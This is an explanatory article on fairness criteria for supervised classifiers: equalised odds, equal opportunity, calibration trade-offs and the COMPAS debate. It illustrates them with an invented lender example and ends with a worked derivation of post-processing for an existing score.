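# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning and the case for additional features

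## How a classifier sorts people and how its errors are counted

Equality of opportunity in supervised learning is a standard for judging automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. It compares the mistakes that a decision rule makes in different groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and showed how a lender can adjust an existing score to achieve this. They also argued that this standard moves the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender, which gives the lender a reason to collect information that predicts better in every group. The strength of that argument depends on where prediction errors come from and which of them new information can remove.

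### From a record to a decision

Supervised learning uses past cases whose outcomes are known. For a lender, these are former borrowers. Each case pairs the borrower's features, the recorded facts that the lender may use, with a target, the outcome that the lender wants to predict. Here the target is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm looks for a relation between features and target in these cases and uses it to score new applicants. Ideally, an applicant's score is the share of people with the same features who repay. The lender accepts everyone who scores above a threshold and refuses everyone below it. The whole rule that leads from features to decision is called a classifier.

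The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups across which we compare the classifier's errors. It may or may not be one of the features, but leaving it out rarely conceals it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that many features that each correlate only slightly with sex, such as a visit to a particular website, can together predict it with high accuracy.

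The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and used 620 as their reference cutoff because lenders commonly use it for prime-rate loans. That cutoff corresponds to an 18% default rate, where default means falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. A lender who uses this cutoff acts as if lending to one defaulter were as bad as turning away 82/18, or about four and a half, people who would have repaid. A lender who considers the two mistakes equally bad accepts anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying.

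### Counting the errors

Suppose a lender has 1,000 Blue and 1,000 Green applicants, and half of each group would repay. The lender uses one feature, a credit record that is either good or poor. Among Blue applicants, 80% of those who would repay have a good record, and so do 20% of those who would default. Green applicants have few past loans on file, and their records predict repayment less accurately. Among them, 60% of those who would repay have a good record, but so do 40% of those who would default. The lender accepts everyone with a good record, whichever group they belong to.

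| | Blue | Green | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Would default, accepted | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Errors | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The lender accepts 500 people from each group, so its higher error rate for Green applicants doesn't show in the acceptance counts. The true positive rate is the share of people with the good outcome whom the classifier accepts. It is 0.8 for Blue (400 of 500 repayers) and 0.6 for Green (300 of 500). The false positive rate is the share of people without the good outcome whom the classifier accepts. It is 0.2 for Blue and 0.4 for Green. A Green applicant who would repay is therefore twice as likely to be refused as a Blue applicant who would repay. The base rate, the share of a group with the good outcome, is 0.5 for both groups. The groups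 differ only in the quality of the lender's information about them.

"Positive" means "would repay" throughout. Barocas and colleagues warn that writers on lending often use "positive" to mean default instead, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

No rule that uses only this record can make fewer than 600 errors, even if the lender also knows each applicant's group. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains how to find the rule with the fewest errors. For each value of the feature, the lender counts the cases with each outcome and predicts the more common one. Among Green applicants with good records, 300 would repay and 200 would default, so the lender should accept them. Among those with poor records the numbers are reversed, so it should refuse them. Changing either decision adds 100 errors. The same decisions are best for Blue applicants, where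 the split is 400 to 100.

The table includes people whom the lender refused but who would have repaid. A real lender can't count them, because it never sees what they would have done. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, had to work around this in their study of American mortgages, partly by looking at whether rejected applicants kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans.

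### The ROC curve

A rule's results for each group can be plotted as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. The lender's rule puts Blue at (0.2, 0.8) and Green at (0.4, 0.6). A perfect classifier accepts every repayer and no defaulter, which puts it in the top left corner, at (0, 1). Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), and accepting everyone gives (1, 1).

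The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) joins the points that a score produces as its threshold moves. Suppose the score is the share of people with a given record who repay. For Blue, it is 0.8 for a good record and 0.2 for a poor one. A threshold above 0.8 admits nobody, one between the two values admits people with good records, and one below 0.2 admits everybody. Blue's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) and then to (1, 1). Green's scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so its curve bends at (0.4, 0.6), much closer to the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A score with hundreds of values, such as a commercial credit score, produces many small steps that look like a smooth arc.

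A lender that ignores the records and accepts people at random will, on average, get a point on that straight line between the corners. If it accepts 30% of a group, it will on average accept 150 of the 500 repayers and 150 of the 500 defaulters, which is the point (0.3, 0.3). Other percentages give other points on the line.

Lots can also mix two sensible rules. Suppose that the lender tosses a coin for each Green applicant, applies the usual rule on heads and refuses on tails. It then accepts about half of the 300 repayers and half of the 200 defaulters with good records, so Green moves to (0.2, 0.3), exactly halfway between (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.6). In general, using one rule with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p* gives

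false positive rate = *p* × FPR₁ + (1 − *p*) × FPR₂,

true positive rate = *p* × TPR₁ + (1 − *p*) × TPR₂,

where FPR and TPR are the two rates of each rule. As *p* runs from 0 to 1, the point travels along the line between the two rules. This is why straight segments join the points on the curve, and why a lender can reach everything between a group's curve and the diagonal. Nothing above the curve is reachable with that score. At a false positive rate of 0.2 the lender can accept 80% of Blue repayers but only 30% of Green ones, and no choice of threshold or coin will change that. Equalised odds, the stricter of the two criteria that Hardt and colleagues propose, would require both groups to sit at the same point.

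In the 2003 credit data, Hardt and colleagues drew one curve for each of four racial groups and found that the score classified white people more accurately than the minority groups. They caution that a lower curve means the score is less informative for that group, not that the group behaves differently. With the invented lender, for example, Blue and Green default at exactly the same rate, but their curves are far apart.

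The area under the curve measures how informative a score is. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer outscores a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, Blue's record gives 0.8 and Green's gives 0.6. On this measure, Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used American credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. The gap between Blue and Green is in the same direction but larger, at 25%.

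### Noise

Of two Green applicants with good records, one may repay and the other default. The lender sees only the record, so any algorithm must give both the same score. A lottery might treat them differently, but it is as likely to favour the defaulter as the repayer. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, define noise as the error that remains with any learning algorithm, even one that makes the best possible use of the available features, and suggest thinking of it as the effect of unobserved variables. Since the lender already follows the best rule for its one feature, all 600 of its errors are noise, and Green has twice as much noise as Blue.

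Rich data can still be very noisy. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 using 12,942 features from a long-running American survey, covering birth to age nine. The best attempt scored 0.19, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the survey and found some of the reasons. An algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, who reported 1.75. In the term that counted, he was attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. A girl called Bella lost her father after the researchers had collected the last features.

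No survey taken at age nine could have contained either fact. Similarly, a lender cannot know that an applicant will lose a job a year after taking the loan. But Lundberg and colleagues also trace noise to facts that somebody could have recorded in time but did not, or recorded too coarsely. A mark of good or poor is about as coarse as a credit record can get. Better features can reduce only this second kind of noise.

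Statisticians often call noise "irreducible error", but it is irreducible only while the features stay fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of two classes that overlap when described by one feature and separate completely when a second is added. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that nobody can know whether an outcome is already being predicted as well as possible, because a feature that no one has yet measured might predict it better. This is a good reason not to declare people unpredictable, but it doesn't assure a lender that such a feature exists or would be cheap to collect.

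### More people or more facts about each person

A lender that wants "more data" may want more past borrowers, with the same facts recorded for each, or more variables, meaning additional facts about every borrower.

Data on more people helps a lender that is still learning its rule. Suppose it has data on only ten former Green borrowers with good records. On average, six of ten such borrowers repay, but about one sample in six will contain more defaulters than repayers. The lender will then conclude that it should refuse Green applicants with good records, and it will make 100 more errors. With 100 former borrowers, the chance of this mistake drops below one in fifty, and with a million it is almost zero. Even with the correct rule, the lender still makes 400 errors on Green applicants.

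Chen and colleagues use "variance" for error that depends on which limited sample a model learned from, and "bias" for error from a model too rigid to fit the pattern. A larger sample can shrink a gap between groups that comes from variance, but they argue that a gap in noise narrows only with the measurement of additional variables. Experiments in *JUCAL* (2026) fit this division. Across six text-classification datasets, a training set ten times larger substantially reduced the estimated uncertainty due to lack of training data, while the uncertainty that the researchers attributed to the outcomes themselves did not fall systematically.

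In credit, too, the gap in accuracy between groups seems to come more from people's credit files than from the algorithms. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried giving disadvantaged groups more weight, but neither step did much to close the gap. They found that differences in what the files contained, including the number of loans and years of history, explained roughly half of it, and they attributed the rest to differences in how defaults are reported and how predictable default is within each group.

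Many Americans cannot be given a credit score. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 2.7% of adults had no credit record in December 2020 and another 9.8% had one too sparse or too stale to score. They also correct a widely cited 2015 report's figure for the share of adults without a record in 2010, from 11.0% to 5.8%. They left the breakdown by group to later work.

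In the later version of their study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg's team describe a drawback of adding variables. More features lower the noise but may raise the error that comes from learning on a limited sample. One yes-or-no feature sorts borrowers into two groups, and a lender can count each group with confidence. Twenty such features allow more than a million combinations, so a lender with 2,000 past borrowers would have no data on nearly all of them.

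## What equalised odds and equal opportunity require, and what they cannot show

The lender refuses 40% of the Green applicants who would repay and 20% of the Blue ones, although it reads every credit record in the same way. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria for judging gaps of this kind. Both require that, among people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay, a person's group make no difference to the decision.

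### The two definitions

Let *A* be the protected attribute, *Y* the target (1 if the person would repay, 0 if not) and *Ŷ* the decision (1 if the lender accepts, 0 if it refuses). A classifier satisfies equalised odds if

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = Blue, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = Green, *Y* = *y*)

for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0. The bar means "among people with", so the equation for *y* = 1 makes the true positive rates equal and the equation for *y* = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. Equal opportunity keeps only the equation for *y* = 1. The lender's rule meets neither criterion, because both of its rates differ between Blue and Green.

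Equal opportunity suits cases where one outcome qualifies people for a benefit, such as a loan, a college place or a promotion. It requires equal acceptance rates across groups only among people with that outcome. A lender that accepts 80% of repayers in both groups satisfies it, even if it lends to 20% of Blue defaulters and 70% of Green defaulters.

A score *R* satisfies equalised odds if it is independent of *A* given *Y*. Repayers in both groups then have the same distribution of scores, as do defaulters, so any single threshold puts both groups at the same point on the ROC plot. Two groups can also have the same curve when their scores differ. If every Green applicant scored 50 points below an otherwise identical Blue one, the curves would coincide, but a given cutoff would fall at a different point for each group. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" rather than "identical".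 Such a score fails equalised odds, but decisions that use a suitable cutoff for each group can satisfy it. The actual Blue and Green curves do not match.

A perfect classifier always meets both criteria, even if far more people repay in one group than in another, because it is at the top left corner of the ROC plot for every group. A lender that accepts everyone, refuses everyone or draws lots also meets them, because its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups. Meeting the criteria therefore does not show that a lender decides well.

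### Ignoring the group, or accepting equal shares

Hiding the group from the classifier is simpler, but it does not ensure equal opportunity. Other features often reveal the group, and hiding it would not help Green applicants because the lender's rule already uses only the credit record. In American credit score data from 2003, using one cutoff for all races made it significantly harder for Black people who would not default to qualify than for others.

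Hiding group membership from a model can even hurt the people this is meant to protect. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, plotted its scores against reoffending rates in Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who trusts the score will overestimate women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

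Demographic parity ignores outcomes and compares only the shares of people accepted:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = Blue) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = Green).

The lender accepts 50% of each group, so it meets this criterion exactly, even though it refuses Green repayers at twice the rate of Blue ones. It could do much worse and still meet the criterion, for instance by accepting the 500 Blue repayers and 500 randomly chosen Green applicants. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without malice when a lender has little data on one group.

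Demographic parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ. If 50% of one group and 40% of another would repay, a lender that accepted exactly the repayers would fail. Equalised odds allows a gap in acceptances here, and McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, worked out its size:

gap in acceptance rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

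If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, a ten-point gap in base rates becomes a six-point gap in acceptance rates. Better predictions bring the acceptance gap closer to ten points. Blue and Green have equal base rates, so equalised odds would guarantee demographic parity for them, but the lender's rule shows that they can have demographic parity without equalised odds.

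By the formula, if base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if its true and false positive rates are equal. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank with 6,000 experienced workers among its mortgage applicants, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 do. A classifier that preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group satisfies both criteria, but it selects applicants at the same rate whether or not they repay, as a lottery would. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal frameworks rely on demographic parity because it requires no knowledge of who would have repaid, and they recommend checking the base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

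### What the criteria leave out

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on how often each combination of outcome, group and prediction occurs. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, there are eight combinations, and an auditor needs only the share of cases in each. This is useful because many commercial scores are secret, and an auditor can test them without knowing how they work. But very different processes can produce the same eight shares, as Hardt and colleagues show with two scenarios.

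In both scenarios, half the population has *A* = 1 and half has *A* = −1. About 88% of the first group and 12% of the second would repay.

In Scenario I, the lender has two features. *X*₁ reveals the group, as the language spoken at home might. *X*₂ describes a person's financial activity. It averages 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average, and it is independent of group among people with the same outcome. The most accurate score is the sum *X*₁ + *X*₂. Someone with *X*₂ = 0 has an 88% chance of repaying in the group with *A* = 1 and a 12% chance in the other, so people with the same financial activity get different scores depending on their group. Using *X*₂ alone as the score satisfies equalised odds.

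In Scenario II, the lender has one feature, wealth (*X*₃). A person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, but one group is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth, but to satisfy equalised odds the lender must subtract the group label *A* (1 or −1) from it. Two people from different groups who both have a wealth of 0.5 have the same 73% chance of repaying, but after the correction one scores −0.5 and the other 1.5.

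Many people would consider using the most accurate score to be profiling in Scenario I but not directly discriminatory in Scenario II. Yet the outcome, the group, the most accurate score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both, so no oblivious test can reject the score in one scenario and accept it in the other. In both scenarios, a lender that accepts anyone with a better than even chance of repaying accepts about 98% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in one group, and about 50% of repayers and 2% of defaulters in the other.

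Access to the features hardly helps, because the data fit both scenarios equally well, and fit just as well a third account in which wealth is the sum of the other two features. To tell the scenarios apart, an auditor has to know something about how group, wealth and repayment affect each other. The correction stops the lender from using ancestry in Scenario I, but holds equally wealthy people to different standards in Scenario II. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate, and caution that meeting their criteria does not prove a score is fair.

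### The conflict with calibration

The most accurate score in these scenarios fails equalised odds, but it is calibrated once the lender converts it to a probability. Among people to whom it gives a 73% chance of repaying, 73% repay in each group. The corrected score satisfies equalised odds but is not calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters. All three hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

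The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *m*₁ be the average score of repayers and *m*₀ that of defaulters, the same in both groups. Then each group satisfies

*p* = *p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀, which rearranges to *p* × (1 − *m*₁ + *m*₀) = *m*₀.

If two different values of *p* solve this equation, the bracket must be zero. That makes *m*₀ zero and *m*₁ one, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if a score approximately meets all three conditions, either its predictions must be close to perfect or the base rates must be close to equal.

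Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Blue and Green have the same base rate and calibrated scores (0.8 and 0.2 for Blue, 0.6 and 0.4 for Green), but Blue repayers score 0.68 on average and Green repayers 0.52. The theorem does not force this gap on the lender, which could meet all the conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, though that score would not help it distinguish applicants who will repay from those who won't. It could also meet them with records that predicted as well for Green applicants as for Blue ones.

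The conflict became famous through COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased against Black defendants, counting a score of five or more as high risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reports that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants whom police did not rearrest had a high-risk score (44.9%), compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). If release is the benefit, as a loan is in lending, these high-scoring defendants had the good outcome but the tool marked them for refusal. Among defendants whom police did rearrest, 28.0% of Black and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which was also true.

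Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right with an equation for yes-or-no decisions. In the lender's terms it reads

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR,

where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who repay. For Blue this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the lender's table. Now take a group with a base rate of 20%, and keep PPV and the true positive rate at 0.8. The false positive rate has to fall to 0.05. If an acceptance means the same in two groups with different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ. In Chouldechova's Broward County data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in error rates was certain at any cutoff where a high-risk label was equally reliable for both.

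A calibrated score can still meet equalised odds when base rates differ, because a lender decides at one threshold and the error rates need to be equal only there. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 Violet applicants would repay and that, as in Blue, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have good records. Good records then belong to 320 repayers and 120 defaulters, so the calibrated score for a good record is 0.73. For a poor record it is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts everyone with a good record, and both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, although their base rates are 50% for Blue and 40% for Violet. However, accepted Violet applicants repay less often than accepted Blue ones (73% against 80%), and at a threshold of 0.75 the lender would refuse every Violet applicant while still accepting Blue applicants with good records.

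Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derived the exact conditions under which calibrated scores can give groups equal error rates at a given threshold. Their method searches for the most accurate score that meets both requirements, which may be less accurate than the best score without them. On COMPAS, the method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

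Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend the conflict to other criteria in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They show that if base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of three criteria: demographic parity, equalised odds and a slightly looser form of calibration, each applied to the whole score. For yes-or-no decisions, they also show that the gap in acceptance rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. With a ten-point gap in base rates, a rule as informative as the lender's is for Blue must therefore have gaps that add up to at least six points. In the example of Blue and Violet, all six points are in the acceptance rates.

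The theorem in their title states that for any finite checklist of criteria a model satisfies, there is another criterion it violates, as long as the two groups' features differ in distribution at all. This holds even if base rates are equal. The result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts any statistical difference between the groups as a violated criterion, including differences that nobody would call unfair. But it is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' point that passing a test does not certify a model as fair.

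### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to requiring equal error rates. If mistakes are equally serious whoever they affect, they argue, the best policy is to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and apply one risk threshold to everyone. People who look equally risky then get the same treatment, whichever group they belong to. But two groups rarely have the same distribution of risk. One may have many people near the threshold while the other has many far from it. A group's error rates depend on this whole distribution, so they will differ even when the lender applies the same threshold to both groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the standard that people at the margin have to meet, but error rates also average over everyone else.

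Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the drawback using data from Broward County, where about 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. If a court should detain anyone with more than a 25% risk, equalising the rates of wrongful detention would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. Because most victims of violence know their attacker, Black communities would bear much of the resulting harm. Both groups could be better off with a single threshold.

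They also deny that a gap in error rates reveals a gap in information. The area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, so the features were about equally informative, but far more Black defendants faced wrongful detention. When they blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people, wrongful detentions fell. These reached the white rate when the area under the curve was 0.57, barely better than guessing, so a court could pass the test by discarding information.

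The rate of wrong high-risk labels also depends on how many people who do not reoffend are arrested. Suppose police began to arrest many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts released all of them as low risk. If 500 such people did not reoffend and were added to the 1,795 Black defendants in ProPublica's data who did not reoffend, the rate would drop from 44.9% to 35% because of a policy that most people would say had harmed the group.

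Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) restate the case in a longer version of the paper, which covers many more definitions of fairness. They argue that such definitions typically lead to policies that some other available policy would beat on every goal. They also worry about practice, and mention a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, that would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

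The weak point in the argument is the phrase "equally risky", because a risk estimate describes a person only as far as the features do. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a group's base rate fixes the average of its risk distribution, and that the spread around that average depends entirely on which features the lender has chosen. The Blue and Green distributions have the same average, 0.5, and differ only because Blue's records are more informative.

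Even when scores are calibrated, the choice of features can make a single threshold for all applicants very harsh on one group. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, it accepts Blue applicants with good records but refuses every Green applicant, including all 500 who would repay, because no Green record indicates more than a 60% chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that deliberately scores applicants by postcode alone and ignores their income and credit history, so creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas have no chance of a loan. They conclude that lenders should use all the data they have. Their earlier paper with three others, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), concedes that collecting more data can lower error rates without abandoning the single threshold.

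The two sides disagree less than it seems. If groups differ in their base rates, better information may not close the gap in error rates unless it makes prediction perfect, and Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that the gap alone proves nothing about the lender. If one group's features are less informative, part of the gap comes from the lender's data. A lender cannot tell which explanation applies from its error rates alone. It should also compare the groups' base rates and areas under the ROC curves, and check whether its target is sound. Arrests, for instance, may reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes.

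### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The philosopher Long thinks that a gap in error rates does not wrong anybody. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two sections of 30 students each. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In Section 2, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Section 1 gets ten Bs, two of them wrong, and Section 2 gets 20, four of them wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A receive a B in Section 1, and 40% do in Section 2. Filbert, one of the four students in Section 2 who wrongly received a B, complains that his section was treated unfairly.

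Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the same teacher would have marked his paper the same way. If belonging to the other group would not have improved anyone's treatment, nobody has a complaint based on the gap, so the gap is not unfair.

This is persuasive for a gap that comes from base rates, but it does not apply to Green applicants. A Green repayer has a reason to wish to be Blue, since a Blue repayer is more likely to have a good record. Long measures a person's risk of error given their score, and Green applicants also do worse on that measure, because 40% of their refusals are wrong, compared with 20% for Blue applicants. Long accepts that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more error than necessary, even if it is calibrated.

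Long also explains why equal opportunity sounds right. Suppose a cave tour is safe only for people under six feet, and 150 people are known to be short enough but there is room for only 120. The fair solution is a lottery, which gives men and women the same 20% chance of missing out. Equal error rates look like this lottery, but a lender does not know who will repay. It can equalise repayers' chances only by setting different thresholds for people who seem equally likely to repay. Long adds that this can hurt the group it is meant to help. If a court gave money to high-risk defendants instead of detaining them, equal error rates would make it harder for Black defendants to qualify.

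Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness, because an obviously fair algorithm that could not be improved can violate all the others, even when base rates are equal. The argument uses coin flips, illustrated here with the lender's numbers. Suppose half of the Blue applicants hold a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the other half hold one that lands heads 20% of the time. For Green applicants, the chances are 60% and 40%. Each coin's chance is printed on its face. The best forecaster predicts heads for every coin above 50%, no matter who holds it. It therefore predicts heads for half of each group, yet it misses 20% of the heads in the Blue group and 40% in the Green group.

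Nobody has wronged the Green group here. But a credit record, unlike the number printed on a coin, leaves out relevant information. Two Green applicants with good records may have quite different chances of repaying, and more detailed records could distinguish them. Hedden's case shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but, as Hedden acknowledges, it leaves open whether they are evidence of unfairness.

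Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply written with three colleagues, which argues that morally different types of prediction call for different constraints. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that makes the disagreement easier to locate. On their view, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects. If a loan is justified because the person will repay, repayers in both groups should have the same prospects, which is equal opportunity. If it is justified by the risk that the lender can observe, people with the same score should have the same prospects, which a single threshold ensures.

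The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a middle position. According to Hedden, she compares the ratio between the two kinds of error across groups and treats a difference as possible evidence of unfairness. A difference may mean that a decision maker minds one mistake less when it falls on a particular group. In the COMPAS data, the rate of wrong high-risk labels was 1.6 times the rate of wrong low-risk labels for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants. For the lender, the ratio is exactly 1 in both groups. The lender weighs the two mistakes the same way for everyone but makes more of both with Green applicants.

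The score still works worse for Green applicants. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that this can be a moral fault in a predictive model, whatever decisions people base on it, if the group is systematically disadvantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one group fares beside another, from non-comparative ones. Green applicants could make the comparative complaint that Blue applicants get better predictions, or the non-comparative one that their own are needlessly poor. Making the predictions for Blue applicants worse would answer the first complaint but not the second, which requires better predictions for Green applicants.

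## How post-processing makes an existing score meet the criteria

A lender that cannot predict better for Green applicants can still use post-processing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts only how its output is turned into decisions. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this so that the decisions meet equalised odds or equal opportunity with the lowest expected loss that the existing output allows. Meeting equal opportunity raises the lender's errors from 600 to 650, and meeting equalised odds raises them to 800.

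### What the adjusted rule may use

Hardt and colleagues call the adjusted rule a derived predictor. It depends only on the existing output and the person's group, and may include randomness. Two people with the same output and group therefore have the same probability of acceptance, whatever else the lender knows about them.

The lender's records take only two values, good and poor, so a derived predictor is defined by four probabilities: the probability of accepting a Blue applicant with a good record, a Blue applicant with a poor record, a Green applicant with a good record, and a Green applicant with a poor record. Under the original rule, these are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

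To choose the numbers, the lender needs to know how often each combination of record, group and outcome occurs among past borrowers. It doesn't need the underlying features or any retraining. Counts for whole groups are enough, so Hardt and colleagues suggest that a lender could do the calculation in a way that protects individual borrowers' privacy. To decide on a new applicant, the lender needs that person's record and group.

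### The error rates each group can reach

The lender has four rules for Blue applicants that involve no chance. It can refuse everyone, accept only people with good records, accept everyone, or accept only people with poor records. On the ROC plot, these rules are at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.2) respectively. By choosing between them at random, the lender can reach any point in the four-sided figure with these corners. It can't reach any point outside, because every derived predictor for Blue is a mixture of the four rules.

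The corners for Green are (0, 0), (0.4, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.4), which make a much thinner parallelogram. In both groups, points below the diagonal are worse than random guessing, so only the triangle above it matters.

Under equalised odds, the point that the groups share must lie in both figures. Green's figure fits inside Blue's, so the lender has to choose a point in Green's. Under equal opportunity, the groups' points only have to be at the same height, so the lender has many more pairs to choose from.

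### Solving for equalised odds

Finding the best point is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constrained quantities are weighted sums of the unknowns, with fixed weights. Computers solve such problems quickly, and this one is small enough to solve by hand.

Let *b*₁ and *b*₀ be the probabilities of accepting Blue applicants with good and poor records, and *g*₁ and *g*₀ the same for Green. If the lender refuses everybody, it makes 1,000 errors, one for each repayer. Accepting all Blue applicants with good records removes 400 of these and adds 100 defaults, a net gain of 300. Accepting those with poor records removes 100 and adds 400. For Green the net effects are 100 in each direction, so

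expected errors = 1,000 − 300 × (*b*₁ − *b*₀) − 100 × (*g*₁ − *g*₀).

Equalised odds adds two constraints:

0.8 × *b*₁ + 0.2 × *b*₀ = 0.6 × *g*₁ + 0.4 × *g*₀ (equal true positive rates),

0.2 × *b*₁ + 0.8 × *b*₀ = 0.4 × *g*₁ + 0.6 × *g*₀ (equal false positive rates).

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6 × (*b*₁ − *b*₀) = 0.2 × (*g*₁ − *g*₀), so the gap in acceptance rates between applicants with good and poor records must be a third as large for Blue applicants as for Green ones. Substituting this into the expected number of errors gives 1,000 − 200 × (*g*₁ − *g*₀). The bracket can't exceed 1, so the minimum is 800, which the lender reaches by accepting every Green applicant with a good record and none with a poor one, as it already did. Adding the two constraints then gives *b*₁ + *b*₀ = 1, so the lender accepts two thirds of Blue applicants with good records and one third of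 those with poor ones.

Both groups are now at (0.4, 0.6), and no Green applicant has gained anything. Among Blue applicants, the lender accepts 300 repayers instead of 400 and 200 defaulters instead of 100. The effect is the same as if the lender read one Blue record in three and tossed a fair coin for the other Blue applicants. Critics have objected to imposing such a lottery on people.

For yes-or-no predictions, the best point never lies strictly inside the shared region. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) uses this fact to narrow the search to a short list of candidates. In this case, the best point is the tip of Green's triangle.

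### Solving for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity does not require the groups to have equal false positive rates. The lender can therefore pick one true positive rate for both groups and then find the lowest false positive rate that the score allows for each group at that true positive rate.

At a true positive rate of 0.8, Blue stays where it was. Green has to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, so the lender must accept 100 more Green repayers. These come from the 200 Green repayers with poor records, so the lender accepts half of all Green applicants with poor records. That includes half of the 300 defaulters with poor records, which raises Green's false positive rate from 0.4 to 0.7. The lender has 100 fewer wrong refusals and 150 more defaults, so the total rises by 50, to 650.

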